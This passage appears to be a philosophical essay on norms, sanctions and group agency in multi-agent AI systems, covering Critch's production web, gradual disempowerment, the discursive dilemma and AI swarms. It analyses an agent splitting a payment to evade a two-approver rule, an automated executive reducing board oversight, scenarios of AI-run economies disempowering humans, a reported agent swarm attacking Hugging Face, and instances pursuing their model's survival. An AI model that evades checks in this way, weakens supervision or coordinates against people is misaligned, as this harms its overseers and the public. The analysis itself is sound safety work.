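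Permissions are also hard to fit into the argument. Aldewereld and colleagues leave them out when they translate norms into tests for violations, because an agent can't violate a permission. So an institution contains at least two kinds of rule that nobody can break.

A defender might answer that powers matter only because duties depend on them. An approval would be pointless if the payer could ignore it, and money would be worthless if nobody accepted it. Searle held that institutional facts depend on people's continued acceptance of them. But in AMELI an approval can move the scene to its next state automatically, and a script can then send the payment. Constitutive rules and regimentation are enough to run that part of the office. Outside it, the supplier must still accept the transfer as payment, but accepting that something counts as money is different from deciding whether to obey a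 rule.

Constitutive rules also determine what the other rules apply to. A law on personal data has no definite effect in an institution until somebody specifies what counts as personal data there. Grossi and colleagues set aside this problem of specification to concentrate on enforcement, but the problem can make a rule fail even when everyone obeys it.

### Sanctions that deter nobody

Sanctions can work by removing violators as well as by threatening them. A threat works only on someone who can take it into account, but removal doesn't require this. Imagine a purchasing platform with 16 simple programs that submit false invoices and never learn. Each month an inspector catches and bans half of those that remain, so only one is left after four months. The bans have nearly eliminated violations without deterring any of the programs.

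Removal works less well if new violators keep arriving. If two join every month just before an inspection that removes half of all violators, the number left afterwards settles at about two, because each inspection then finds four and removes two. Deterrence could do better by discouraging violators from joining. Banning an account also doesn't necessarily remove the program behind it, which its owner may be able to register again under another name.

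Grossi and colleagues compare how sanctions affect four types of agent. Reactive agents respond directly to their surroundings, plan-autonomous agents choose how to reach a goal, goal-autonomous agents also choose between goals, and norm-autonomous agents can judge which goals the norms allow. Only norm-autonomous agents have any concept of a sanction. The others may lose credit after a forbidden act, but they don't understand the loss as a punishment. Reactive and plan-autonomous agents can easily be stopped from reaching their goals, though Grossi and colleagues regard this less as a punishment than as an incentive for the developer to redesign the program. The developer is outside the institution, so the institution may still depend on somebody's norm autonomy even if none of its members has any.

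More sophisticated agents are harder to control. A goal-autonomous agent may find another way to its goal, or pursue a different one. A norm-autonomous agent may treat a fine as a cost. If breaking a rule saves it $200, the fine is $500 and the inspector catches one violation in ten, the expected fine is $50. An agent that cares only about the money will break the rule. If the agent also values compliance in itself, a smaller penalty may be enough to deter it.

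Grossi and colleagues therefore concede that designers who want sanctions to deter must make assumptions about how agents work internally. Probation, for example, works on most people because they take it as a warning, but many programs would not take it that way. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to design an institution without describing its members, because she can regiment rules or remove violators while knowing very little about the members, but she can't choose an effective deterrent.

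### Does each agent have to apply the norms?

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis takes a view close to the original argument's conclusion. He writes that "Each agent applies institutional norms individually", knowing from its role and the applicable rules what it may, must and must not do. He contrasts norms with physical constraints. A concrete barrier stops a car, whereas a red light only forbids it to continue. He also denies that an institution can be reduced to its technical infrastructure. A police agent with access to every database still needs to understand its role, whose orders to follow and the limits of its authority.

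AMELI seems to be a counterexample, since its governors apply the rules and the agents needn't know them. Sifakis could classify its rules as constraints, like the concrete barrier, but then his claim would be true only of institutions that leave some rules breakable. The claim is more plausible for those institutions. For example, software can't filter everything a police officer does, so somebody has to recognise which rules apply in each new situation.

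Sifakis says the central challenge is to explain how a coherent institution emerges when many agents apply norms separately, and he doesn't claim to have solved it. He also argues that a trustworthy agent must understand and respect norms, act intentionally and bear the consequences of its actions, and that current AI systems don't meet these conditions. Together, these points suggest that current AI systems can't yet sustain such an institution by themselves. He supports his claims with examples rather than experiments.

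In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson from similar doubts about AI systems. They would rely less on norms that models internalise in training and more on structures that monitor and sanction models at run time. Their proposal still depends on the agents, because prizes and sanctions change behaviour only if agents respond to them.

In *Engineering Social Order* (2000), Castelfranchi observed that computer scientists try to secure order through rigid rules, constraining infrastructure and security devices. He argued that they also need a more social approach, but did not propose abandoning these constraints.

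### Two payments of $6,000

Suppose the purchasing office changes its limit. Its software now refuses any payment above $10,000 unless a second approver agrees:

for every payment p, amount(p) > 10,000 ⇒ approvals(p) ≥ 2

An agent has to buy a machine for $12,000, and the second approver is on holiday. The agent makes two payments of $6,000 to the same supplier. The software has enforced the rule perfectly, but the rule was meant to ensure that a second person checked large purchases, and nobody has checked this one.

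The agent may not have meant any harm. If a regimented rule is just a fact to the agents under it, a refused payment is an obstacle like a broken connection, and a capable agent looks for a way round it. Or the agent may have known the rule's purpose and decided to evade it, or it may have received two separate invoices for unrelated goods. The software's list of payments looks the same in all three cases, although the first calls for an explanation, the second perhaps for a sanction, and the third for no response. Sifakis makes a similar point about a car that runs a red light, since we can't tell from the act alone whether it didn't know the rule or preferred to take the risk.

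One remedy is a better rule that adds up all payments to the same supplier over 30 days and requires a second approval for any payment that takes the total above $10,000. The first $6,000 payment would go through, and the second would need another approval. An engineer can test this rule on last year's payments before adopting it, and it works on honest agents, dishonest agents and ten-line scripts alike.

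The new rule also creates problems. A supplier that delivers $3,000 of parts every week would reach $12,000 with the fourth delivery, and from then on every routine delivery would need a second approval. An agent could still avoid the rule by buying half of the machine's components from another supplier. The engineer could instead limit the total that each approver may approve alone in a month, say to $40,000. Splitting a purchase wouldn't avoid this limit, because the parts add up to the same total. The limit caps the losses that one careless approver can cause, but it doesn't require a second approval for a $12,000 machine.

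The difficulty is that the software can detect a payment but not a purchase. Two transfers count as one purchase if they pay for one machine, and perhaps also if they pay for two machines that are useless separately. An engineer can add such cases to the definition but is unlikely to think of them all in advance.

The other remedy is an agent that understands the purpose. It would see that the two halves belong together and wait for the second approver, but pay two unrelated invoices without delay. It could also handle unforeseen cases, such as a supplier offering to lease the machine for $900 a month.

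However, someone who understands a rule's purpose may not be willing to serve it. An embezzler, for example, may understand it very well. Accepting a norm doesn't guarantee that someone will serve its purpose either. Castelfranchi argues that people subject to a norm typically adopt it without understanding or sharing its purpose. A clerk could therefore respect the $10,000 limit out of duty and still split the payment in good faith. This makes the case weaker evidence for the original argument than it may seem, because the clerk lacks knowledge of the purpose, not norm autonomy.

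The office could at least state the purpose in the message that refuses a payment, which would take almost no extra effort. It should test this before relying on it, since the agents in Regmi and colleagues' simulated town received thousands of readable explanations and behaved much as before. An agent that acts on its own reading of the purpose may also make exceptions that the manager would reject.

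A rule is better where the office can measure what it cares about, such as the total that one approver can lose, but understanding is better where the office can't define in advance what it wants to catch. Not every participant needs that understanding. The software could let both $6,000 payments through and list every pair of payments to one supplier that together exceed $10,000. A reviewer would then ask what each pair was for. The reviewer needs judgement and a willingness to use it, but the agent that makes the payments can remain a simple script.

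## Can a social process run regardless of who carries out its steps?

In an engineer's design for the purchasing office, somebody or something fills the payer's role, even if it is only a ten-line script. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann left even the role's occupant out of the system. In *Social Systems* (1984), he argued that a social system consists of communications, and that the people who communicate belong to its surroundings.

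Luhmann thought that communication needs people but that their thoughts are not part of it, just as a conversation needs air but the air is not part of the conversation. Suppose the approver suspects that an invoice is forged but approves it anyway. The payer can respond only to the approval, so the suspicion makes no difference to him.

For Luhmann, a communication combines information, the act of uttering it and an understanding of it. The understanding shows only in the communication that follows. A message reading "$9,000 for the new pump" works as a request once a reply treats it as one, whatever its sender intended. A social system lasts as long as its communications keep leading to further communications. Luhmann described the economy this way, as payments that make further payments possible, since whoever receives money can spend it.

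This explains how an office can carry on while its members privately think different things. But the approver's suspicion could also have led him to refuse the invoice. Luhmann's theory lets us describe either decision equally well after the approver has sent it. To predict which one he will send, we need either facts about him or a record of what usually happens.

### Models made of messages

The sociologist Thomas Malsch and the computer scientist Christoph Schlieder proposed modelling communication this way in *Communication Without Agents?* (2004). Malsch and his colleagues developed communication-oriented modelling, which represents published messages, such as scientific papers or forum posts, and the references between them. A message's visibility fades with time but rises whenever a new message refers to it. If one of two equally good papers happens to get the first few citations,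 it becomes more visible and tends to attract more citations. A model like this can produce a few famous papers and many forgotten ones without representing any scientists, though the modeller must still assume that somebody keeps reading and writing.

Matthias Nickles, Michael Rovatsos and Gerhard Weiss applied Luhmann's ideas to software in *Expectation-Oriented Modeling* (2005). They treat each program as a black box. An observer records the messages that programs exchange and estimates how likely each kind of message is to follow another. Suppose that the purchasing office has handled 1,000 requests, of which the approver approved 900, and that the payer paid 891 of those. The observer would then expect

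request → approval: 900/1,000 = 0.90

approval → payment: 891/900 = 0.99

request → payment: 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891

If 50 requests arrive tomorrow, she can predict about 45 payments while knowing nothing about the clerks' beliefs or goals.

The approach also uses Luhmann's distinction between expectations that people revise when events disappoint them and expectations that they keep anyway, which he thought of as norms. If the approver starts refusing a fifth of all requests, the observer lowers her estimate of how often requests are approved. But if the payer pays an unapproved invoice, the observer may still expect payments to follow approvals and treat this one as a violation. An engineer can therefore represent a norm without saying whether the payer accepts it, although somebody still has to maintain the expectation.

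Such a model works well while the participants behave as before. Suppose a new approver takes over and never refuses anything. After 100 more requests, an observer who pools all her records would estimate the approval rate at 91% (1,000 out of 1,100), when the true rate is now 100%. She could give recent messages more weight, but she would still have to wait for them. Someone who knew the new approver could have warned her on the first day.

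### Walking to a restaurant

Some social processes might continue even when different people take over their steps. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls these robust agent-agnostic processes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic, because the person choosing the route may drop to the back and someone else may take over. Critch notes that to keep one walker away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk him out of following his friends.

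Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop, meaning something that corrects deviations from the process's course. For the walkers, the loop is presumably their wish to stay together. Someone who identifies the loop can predict where the group will end up without knowing who will lead. Critch advises against treating the process itself as an agent, so he isn't claiming that the walkers form a group agent.

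The example supports a weaker claim than the name suggests. Any of the walkers could lead, but all of them want dinner and want to stay with the group. If we replaced them with people who had just eaten, nobody would go. The walk to the restaurant would still happen if the participants swapped jobs, but that is a much weaker test than replacing them with participants of a different kind.

### The production web

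Critch's main example is a story about the future, told in several versions. In the first, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry adopt it. The most automated firms trade mainly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Goods become cheap and plentiful, and regulators can't prove that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people realise that the firms are not preserving what humans need, society depends on the firms too heavily to stop them. The firms eventually use up resources such as drinking water and farmland.

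In the second version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the firms, so the firms don't abandon them for digital currencies. Governments also demand detailed reports. Some countries then attract the firms by loosening their rules, and grow rich, while stricter countries follow or lose influence. All three versions end with human extinction because competitive pressure rewards whoever produces faster.

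Many sequences of individual decisions would thus lead to the same ending. But Critch wrote the endings as well as the changes, so the three versions are not a substitution test. They are only as convincing as the competitive pressure they assume, which he more or less acknowledges.

Another of his stories shows how easily an author can overlook a participant who matters. Two countries deter each other with threats of total retaliation. In one version a computer retaliates automatically, and in the other, officers have instructions to retaliate whenever their detection system reports an attack. A false alarm ends the world in both. In 1983, however, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. His job was to pass on warnings, not to launch missiles, but the case still suggests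 that the outcome can depend heavily on whether a person or a script fills the role, and on which person.

Critch considers his agent-agnostic view of such a disaster compatible with an agent-focused one, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body without contradicting each other. In an agent-focused explanation of the production web, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part, whereas in an agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure led to processes that gradually excluded people. The first explanation suggests giving every agent strong preferences against marginalising people. The second suggests reducing the pressure to compete and finding more cooperative ways for firms to interact. He considers both kinds of intervention valuable and "arguably necessary".

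### How selection works, and how it stops

A small calculation shows how competition could change an economy whichever firms are involved. Suppose that fully automated firms start with 1% of all output and grow by 20% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. After t years, the automated firms' share is

0.01 × 1.20^t / (0.01 × 1.20^t + 0.99 × 1.05^t)

The automated firms' share is about 22% after 25 years, passes one half in year 35 and reaches 89% after 50 years. The formula has no term for any particular firm, so if one automated firm went bankrupt and another took over its customers, the share would stay the same.

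The calculation does not yet measure harm. The other firms lose most of their share, but their output still grows to more than 11 times its original level. People might still own the automated firms and enjoy what they produce.

It also assumes that nobody responds for 50 years. Suppose governments become worried when the automated firms reach a tenth of output, in year 18, and introduce a tax that cuts those firms' growth to 5%. The share then stays at about 10% permanently. Other responses would speed the process up, such as ordinary firms automating to survive. So the process doesn't depend on which firms automate, but it does depend on whether anyone with enough power decides to slow it down.

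Critch answers this with his third version, in which governments do respond but competition between countries defeats their efforts. A country that is alone in taxing automation loses ground to the others, so an effective response requires an agreement. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in the comments under Critch's post that such an agreement is feasible. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. Shulman thought these powers were few enough to bargain, strong enough to accept some losses and still stay ahead of smaller countries, and highly motivated to avoid their own destruction. Critch nevertheless estimated a chance of 10% or more that competing cultures would gradually give up control until humans died out this century.

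### Where would the harm come from?

The main objection to the production web came from Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people they work for want. He asked in the comments why the shareholders end up so badly off. If each firm's AI served its shareholders, the firm could still automate fully, trade with other automated firms and grow as fast as they do. Competition might determine how much the firms produce and invest, but not what happens to the proceeds. And if food or oxygen ran short, AIs that served people should work as hard to secure them as to power their factories.

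Christiano also doubted that selection against firms serving people would be strong. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average, but one person saves only 95%. He estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, she does even better, keeping about 69% of her original share:

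10,000^(95/99) / 10,000 ≈ 0.69

The earlier calculation gives a similar result if the difference in growth is small. Suppose that firms that ignore people's interests start with 1% of output and grow by 20% a year, while firms that serve people grow by 19%. After 50 years, the first group has only 1.5% of output. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much growth a firm gives up by continuing to serve people.

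Critch's best answer is that supervision slows companies down and competition pushes them to reduce it. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the executive to check in less often, even after it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all boards stop cutting back supervision, but they fail to agree, and none wants to fall behind by stopping alone. Critch added that alignment comes in degrees, and that it is dangerous to treat a nearly aligned system as perfect, because 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is practically zero. This calculation applies only if small errors build up uncorrected, and the meetings were meant to correct them.

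Christiano replied that an AI that satisfies its board on each decision while drifting away from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment. If so, the story does depend on a failure inside individual firms. Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't foresee the danger and arrange an agreement between their companies. A third suggested that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how hard the checks are. If one team could do them in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and competition caused most of the harm. If they required a large fraction of the effort that training the system did, misalignment looks like the main problem.

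Christiano's objection also assumes that serving shareholders means serving their interests as people. A commenter pointed out that firms mostly try to raise the value of their shares, which can conflict with those interests. A company can become more valuable by polluting the river its shareholders drink from, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own.

Christiano seems right that competition isn't enough to produce the harm. He asked Critch for an example of how production-maximising parts of different societies would cooperate so well that they overwhelmed everyone else. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but firms that served people could make the same agreement. Slow human supervision is a more plausible source of disadvantage, since it could reduce a firm's growth by much more than one percentage point if its rivals made decisions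 thousands of times faster.

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he called similar in many ways. Its title presents the disaster as a failure of alignment, whereas Critch emphasised a failure to coordinate. One reader comparing the stories thought that greatly reducing either failure would leave neither story very plausible. If so, both failures affect the outcome, and an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete.

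### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument from firms to culture and the state. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence through many small steps, without a sudden jump in what AI can do or any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need weakens, and a loss of influence in one area makes losses elsewhere more likely. For example, a government that gets its revenue from automated firms has less reason to listen to voters, who then find it harder to get a share of what those firms earn.

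The argument is another reply to Christiano. A member of Kulveit's group explained in an online discussion that organisations, not individual people, develop and use most AI systems. An AI could therefore do exactly what its user wants, but that user could be a company or a ministry, which may serve people much less well than it appears to. On this account, people can lose control even if each machine is aligned with its user.

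*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls gradual disempowerment a useful lens on misalignment and concentrated power but doubts that it is an important separate risk. Its author had not heard of a version that does not rely on misalignment, leaves all humans without power rather than most of them, and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or a coup that uses AI. The second condition is important because, if a few owners still control the automated firms, most people may have lost their influence but humanity as a whole has not, and the remedy might be to redistribute the shares.

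*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people can respond to a gradual loss of influence as it emerges, because they would understand it better once it had begun and could use AI to help deal with it. It contrasts this with a takeover or a coup, where the danger may become apparent too late and powerful AIs or humans will resist any countermeasure.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism from social theory. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it, so society in their account moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to form movements for and against AI, and governments to take different paths. He also points out that people act on their interpretation of events. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will and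 withdraw their money. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause a serious social conflict before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a social singularity.

Jedlička gives good reasons to expect opposition, but not to expect it to succeed. Its success may depend on when it comes. In the calculation above, a strike by everyone who works outside the automated firms would stop 90% of output in year 18 but only 11% in year 50. This weakens the claim that people can respond later, because the process may also reduce their power to respond. But people who understand this, unlike ants or random traders, have a reason to act early.

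Competition may not be necessary for people to lose control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with no rivals could rationally choose a strategy that led to the same result, even if its goals included human welfare. People might keep their formal authority but lose real influence, and a measure of their welfare might show little loss. If this is right, an agreement between firms or countries to compete less would remove only one route to the outcome. The loss of control would also not be enough to show that competition had caused it. Establishing that would require knowing whether the AIs would have behaved differently without rivals, which is a question about the agents.

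## Can the organisation itself be the agent?

Critch warned against treating a process such as a group's walk to a restaurant as an agent. Some philosophers think that better-organised collectives are agents. If they are right, coordination may involve an autonomous agent that is the firm or committee itself, not any of its participants.

Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this view in their book *Group Agency* (2011), but only for some collectives. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out three conditions that any agent must meet:

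- It has representations, which encode its beliefs about how things are.
- It has goals, which encode how it would like things to be.
- It has a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with its beliefs.

List himself meets them when he believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it.

Each pedestrian in a crowd has a destination and some idea of how to reach it, but the crowd itself has neither. If the police close a street, the crowd may take a new route, but only because each person looks for a way round.

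A firm may meet all three conditions. Its accounts and reports represent its situation, its board sets targets, and its staff act on both. Suppose the accounts show a product is losing money and the board drops it. The staff stop making it, even those who privately think sales would have recovered. List allows for deep disagreement and even power struggles inside a group agent, as long as we still need to ascribe agency to the whole group to explain what the group does.

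Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent. List thinks that when workers go on strike, agency remains with the individuals, even if they share an intention. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with an evolutionary account of how individuals synchronise their intentions, which draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello. An individualist will ask why synchronised individuals can explain strikes but not firms. List and Pettit's answer relies on a problem about voting.

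### Three agents vote on a payment

Suppose the purchasing office replaces its approver with a panel of three AI agents. The office pays an invoice if, and only if, the payment is due and the payee is verified:

pay ⇔ due ∧ verified

The agents judge one invoice as follows.

| | The payment is due | The payee is verified | Therefore pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
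| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent has applied the rule correctly, but the majority judgements are inconsistent with it. Most agents judge that the payment is due and most judge that the payee is verified, yet most reject the payment, a result known as the discursive dilemma.

The office can avoid the contradiction in two ways. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the agents vote only on whether to pay, and the panel refuses. Under a premise-based procedure, they vote only on the two premises, and the rule determines the rest:

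pay = majority(due) ∧ majority(verified)

The panel then pays. Its three judgements are consistent, but it has paid an invoice that two of its three members would have refused.

The members' opinions about whether to pay don't determine the premise-based decision. On another panel, A might accept both premises while B and C reject both. Again one member is for paying and two are against, but this time the majority rejects both premises, so the panel refuses.

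If payment also depends on a third premise, such as whether the amount matches the order, the panel can pay even though every member would refuse. This happens when each agent doubts a different premise, because each premise still gets two votes out of three. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes a similar case in which three employees decide whether to give up some pay. A majority supports each criterion for the sacrifice, but all three would vote against it.

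The premise-based procedure is sometimes the less permissive one. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit discusses three judges who must grant a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge objects only to the evidence, another only to the confession, and the third to neither. Two judges would therefore grant a retrial, but neither ground has a majority, so the court refuses under the premise-based procedure.

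In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can solve the problem if it settles each question by counting only the votes on that question, gives every member equal weight, and treats every statement and its denial the same way. The votes in the table are enough to show this.

- If two votes out of three are enough to accept a statement, the panel accepts "due", "verified" and "don't pay", which contradict the office's rule.
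- If two votes are not enough, the panel must accept the denial instead, since it has to decide every question. It then accepts "not due", "not verified" and "pay", which also contradict the rule.

A panel that must always be consistent therefore has to give something up. It could let one member decide everything, or treat some questions differently from others, as the premise-based procedure does.

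### From voting to group autonomy

One can argue from this result to group agency as follows:

- Premise 1: a group that pursues goals over time needs judgements that are consistent with each other.
- Premise 2: it can't reliably get them by counting its members' votes question by question.
- Premise 3: it therefore needs a procedure that may commit it to judgements most of its members reject.
- Premise 4: if we can't explain what a group does without ascribing judgements and goals to it, we have good reason to think that it has them.
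- Conclusion: some groups have beliefs and goals of their own, and are agents in addition to their members.

Premise 1 is reasonable. If the office accepts that it owes money to a verified supplier but refuses to pay, it can't give the supplier a reason or decide whether to record a debt. Premise 2 follows from the proof, at least for voting rules that treat all members the same and all questions the same. Premise 3 omits the option of letting one member decide everything, but few committees would want that.

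Premise 4 comes from List's 2021 paper, which applies the same principle to physics. We can't explain some physical phenomena without gravity, which gives us a provisional reason to believe gravity is real. List thinks agency is similarly indispensable for explaining firms and states. For example, economists model a firm as a profit-maximising actor, and international relations scholars modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players.

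However, the conclusion follows only if some groups satisfy the condition in premise 4, and the voting result doesn't show that any do. Someone can accept that result and still deny that anyone needs to ascribe beliefs to the panel.

### Can we explain the panel through its members?

The panel's judgements still depend entirely on what its members do and on the procedure that combines their votes. List accepts that a group can't act unless some of its members act. He claims that the group's judgement on a question isn't generally a function of the members' judgements on that same question. But anyone who knows the six votes on the two premises can calculate the decision by applying the formula. The dilemma therefore rules out one simple way of reducing the group's judgements to its members' judgements, but not a slightly more complicated one.

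The group's judgement may nevertheless explain a payment better than the individual votes do. Three agents can vote on two premises in 64 ways, and 16 of these lead to a payment. In 6 of the 16, most of the agents would have voted against paying. The fact that the panel accepted both premises covers all 16 cases, while a list of who voted for what covers only one. List and Spiekermann defended this kind of explanation for social facts in general. Its wider coverage is a good reason to describe the panel as a unit but a weak reason to call it an agent, since the pressure in a tyre, which is not an agent, also summarises many arrangements of molecules.

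Members who care about the outcome create a further difficulty. Suppose B expects the premise-based procedure to lead to a payment and wants to prevent it. B can vote against the premise that the payment is due, even though it believes the premise. Only A then votes for it, so the panel refuses the payment. If we ascribe beliefs only to the panel, it seems to have stopped believing that the payment is due, although the evidence about the invoice hasn't changed. We need B's goal to explain the change. The individualist therefore explains the result better whenever members vote strategically, which a panel of simple scripts would not do.

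### Is group agency a useful fiction?

Another objection is that talk of a firm's beliefs or intentions is shorthand. "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" might just mean that its managers or shareholders intend this. List replies that scientists need such talk to explain what firms do, and that it is therefore more than a metaphor.

The success of models that treat firms as rational actors is weaker evidence that firms are agents than it seems. The markets of random traders showed that a model can predict an outcome correctly even when nothing in the system corresponds to the goals in the model.

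List's own position partly allows for this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system is an intentional agent if we can usefully predict much of its behaviour by treating it as one. List counts such predictions as evidence of agency, but thinks that a system is an agent only if it really has representations, goals and the capacity to act on them. We can look for these directly in a firm. An investigator can read the firm's ledger to learn what it takes its debts to be, and can check whether staff act on the ledger even when they privately disagree with it. The case for treating a well-run firm as an agent is therefore fairly good, and it rests more on these records and procedures than on economists' models.

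### When is a procedure an agent?

A spreadsheet can carry out the premise-based procedure by counting two columns of votes and displaying "pay" if both have a majority. It will never contradict the office's rule, but it isn't an agent. A group may need to be consistent to pursue goals, but consistency alone doesn't give it goals.

The voting panel is only a slightly better candidate for agency. It arguably represents whether a payment is due, and it can act by releasing money, but it is hard to identify a goal. Suppose the register of verified suppliers goes offline. The agents can no longer verify anyone, so the panel refuses every invoice and does nothing to fix the problem. If the office had the goal of paying genuine suppliers on time, it would phone them or find another register.

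An investigator could test whether a goal belongs to the group by blocking the usual route to it and replacing some of the members. If the group finds another route whoever its members are, the goal plausibly belongs to the group. But in software, an engineer might instruct every new member to pay suppliers on time, and then the members' own goals would explain the result equally well. The test would be more convincing if the newcomers had only narrow instructions for their roles and the group's records and procedures led them to the new route.

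A group agent may also lack autonomy. The three conditions don't require a group to choose its own goals. On Castelfranchi's account, autonomy is always autonomy from someone, so a firm may be autonomous from its clerks, who can't change its targets, but not from its owners, who can. It has something like goal autonomy from its customers if it adopts their goals only when doing so serves its own. The clerks who carry out its decisions could be simple scripts. An autonomous organisation would then be coordinating members without goal autonomy, which neither the individualist nor the designer of a purely role-based office would have predicted.

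### Groups of AI agents

List (2021) describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence. On his view, agency can run on biological hardware, as in animals, on electronic hardware, as in robots, or on social hardware, as in firms. He adds that people constitute a firm, so its attitudes depend on theirs, whereas the designers of an AI system usually only cause it to exist.

An engineer who builds a panel of three language models causes it to exist but isn't part of it. The three models constitute the panel, so the voting results apply to it and its members just as they would to a human committee.

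List returned to the parallel in an October 2026 interview, *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026). A swarm here is a large number of AI agents working together. He said that groups such as the Roman Catholic Church were arguably humanity's first artificial agents, and that long experience with them offers a template for AI, including for harm that nobody can trace to a responsible person, though not everything would carry over directly. He also repeated that a crowd isn't a group agent even if it has emergent properties, because only suitably organised collectives can satisfy the three conditions.

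Matija Franklin, who works on the safety of AI agents at Google DeepMind, asked List whether recent incidents showed early signs of group agency or were still the work of many individual agents. List called the incidents scary for society but intellectually fascinating. He also talked about the benefits of pooling judgements and described a 1990s study in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller invented an "aggregate student", who gave the class's most common answer to each question of a multiple-choice exam. The aggregate student did much better than the real students' average.

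The office's panel could benefit in the same way. Suppose each agent judges each premise correctly nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent. The two procedures then compare with a single agent as follows.

| | Pays a genuine invoice | Pays when the payment is due but the payee is false |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81.0% | 9.0% |
| Panel, conclusion-based | 90.5% | 2.3% |
| Panel, premise-based | 94.5% | 2.7% |

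The premise-based panel pays more genuine invoices, while the conclusion-based panel is slightly better at stopping payments to false payees. Both are much better than a single agent, but only because the agents' mistakes are independent. If all three agents are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, either panel does as well as one agent.

Better performance doesn't make a group an agent. Miller's aggregate student existed only in his calculations and had no goals. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can, may arrive as societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. That could happen without any of these societies having goals of its own.

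### Was the Hugging Face swarm a group agent?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) reports that the agents formed teams without being told to and called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". Some made sacrifices for the larger effort. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026), AI safety researcher David Krueger compared swarms to bee colonies and suggested that a colony may be better viewed as a single mind.

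The swarm comes closer to meeting List's conditions than a crowd does. Its agents exchanged messages, which could serve as shared representations, and together they had the capacity to act. It is much less clear whether the swarm had a goal of its own. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Such training could give every agent the same goal, which might well lead an agent to sacrifice its own task for the others. The swarm would then resemble List's strikers, who cooperate without forming a group agent. The agents' description of themselves as a collective is little evidence that they formed one agent, because a crowd could describe itself the same way.

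It would be more revealing if a swarm kept to a plan that most of its agents, asked separately, rejected. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a similar effect, in which interaction among language models can overturn their individual preferences. The effect they found doesn't grow in proportion to group size. But a group can depart from its members' preferences without having any goals. In the experiments on conventions, groups settled on a letter that their members had not initially favoured, though nothing in the groups aimed at it. An investigator would also have to show that the swarm defended its plan when something got in the way.

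### What should count as one AI?

Earlier proposals took the individual behind a language model's behaviour to be the model, the single running instance or the persona. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, argues that all three are too closely tied to the computing underneath. He thinks they make it hard to answer questions about what an AI values, how much power it has, or who the parties are when AIs make a deal or come into conflict. He proposes treating a group of instances that act in coordination as the unit of agency, and calls it an AI organisation. He compares it to human examples ranging from freelancers to social movements and nation states.

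Suppose two companies' purchasing offices negotiate over a shared warehouse, and the offices run on six instances of the same model in total. If we count models, one AI is bargaining with itself. If we count instances, there are six AIs, and the two that make the deal may be gone by the next morning. If we count organisations, there are two parties, and each can use its records to keep the agreement after all its instances have been replaced. Variengien's proposal to treat the organisation as the agent gives the most useful answer here, just as we say that two firms signed a contract.

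Variengien's unit is broader than List's, because it requires only coordinated action. A strike, which isn't a group agent for List, might count as an organisation for Variengien. So one can count AI organisations for convenience without accepting that they have minds or goals of their own. Arbel and colleagues would count AI agents by their goals, which might put the boundary somewhere else. If the six instances all cared most about the survival of their common model, they could pursue that goal across both offices, and the two parties to the negotiation would be less separate than they seemed. Variengien recognises a related problem, since he thinks it matters which notion of self AIs will adopt.

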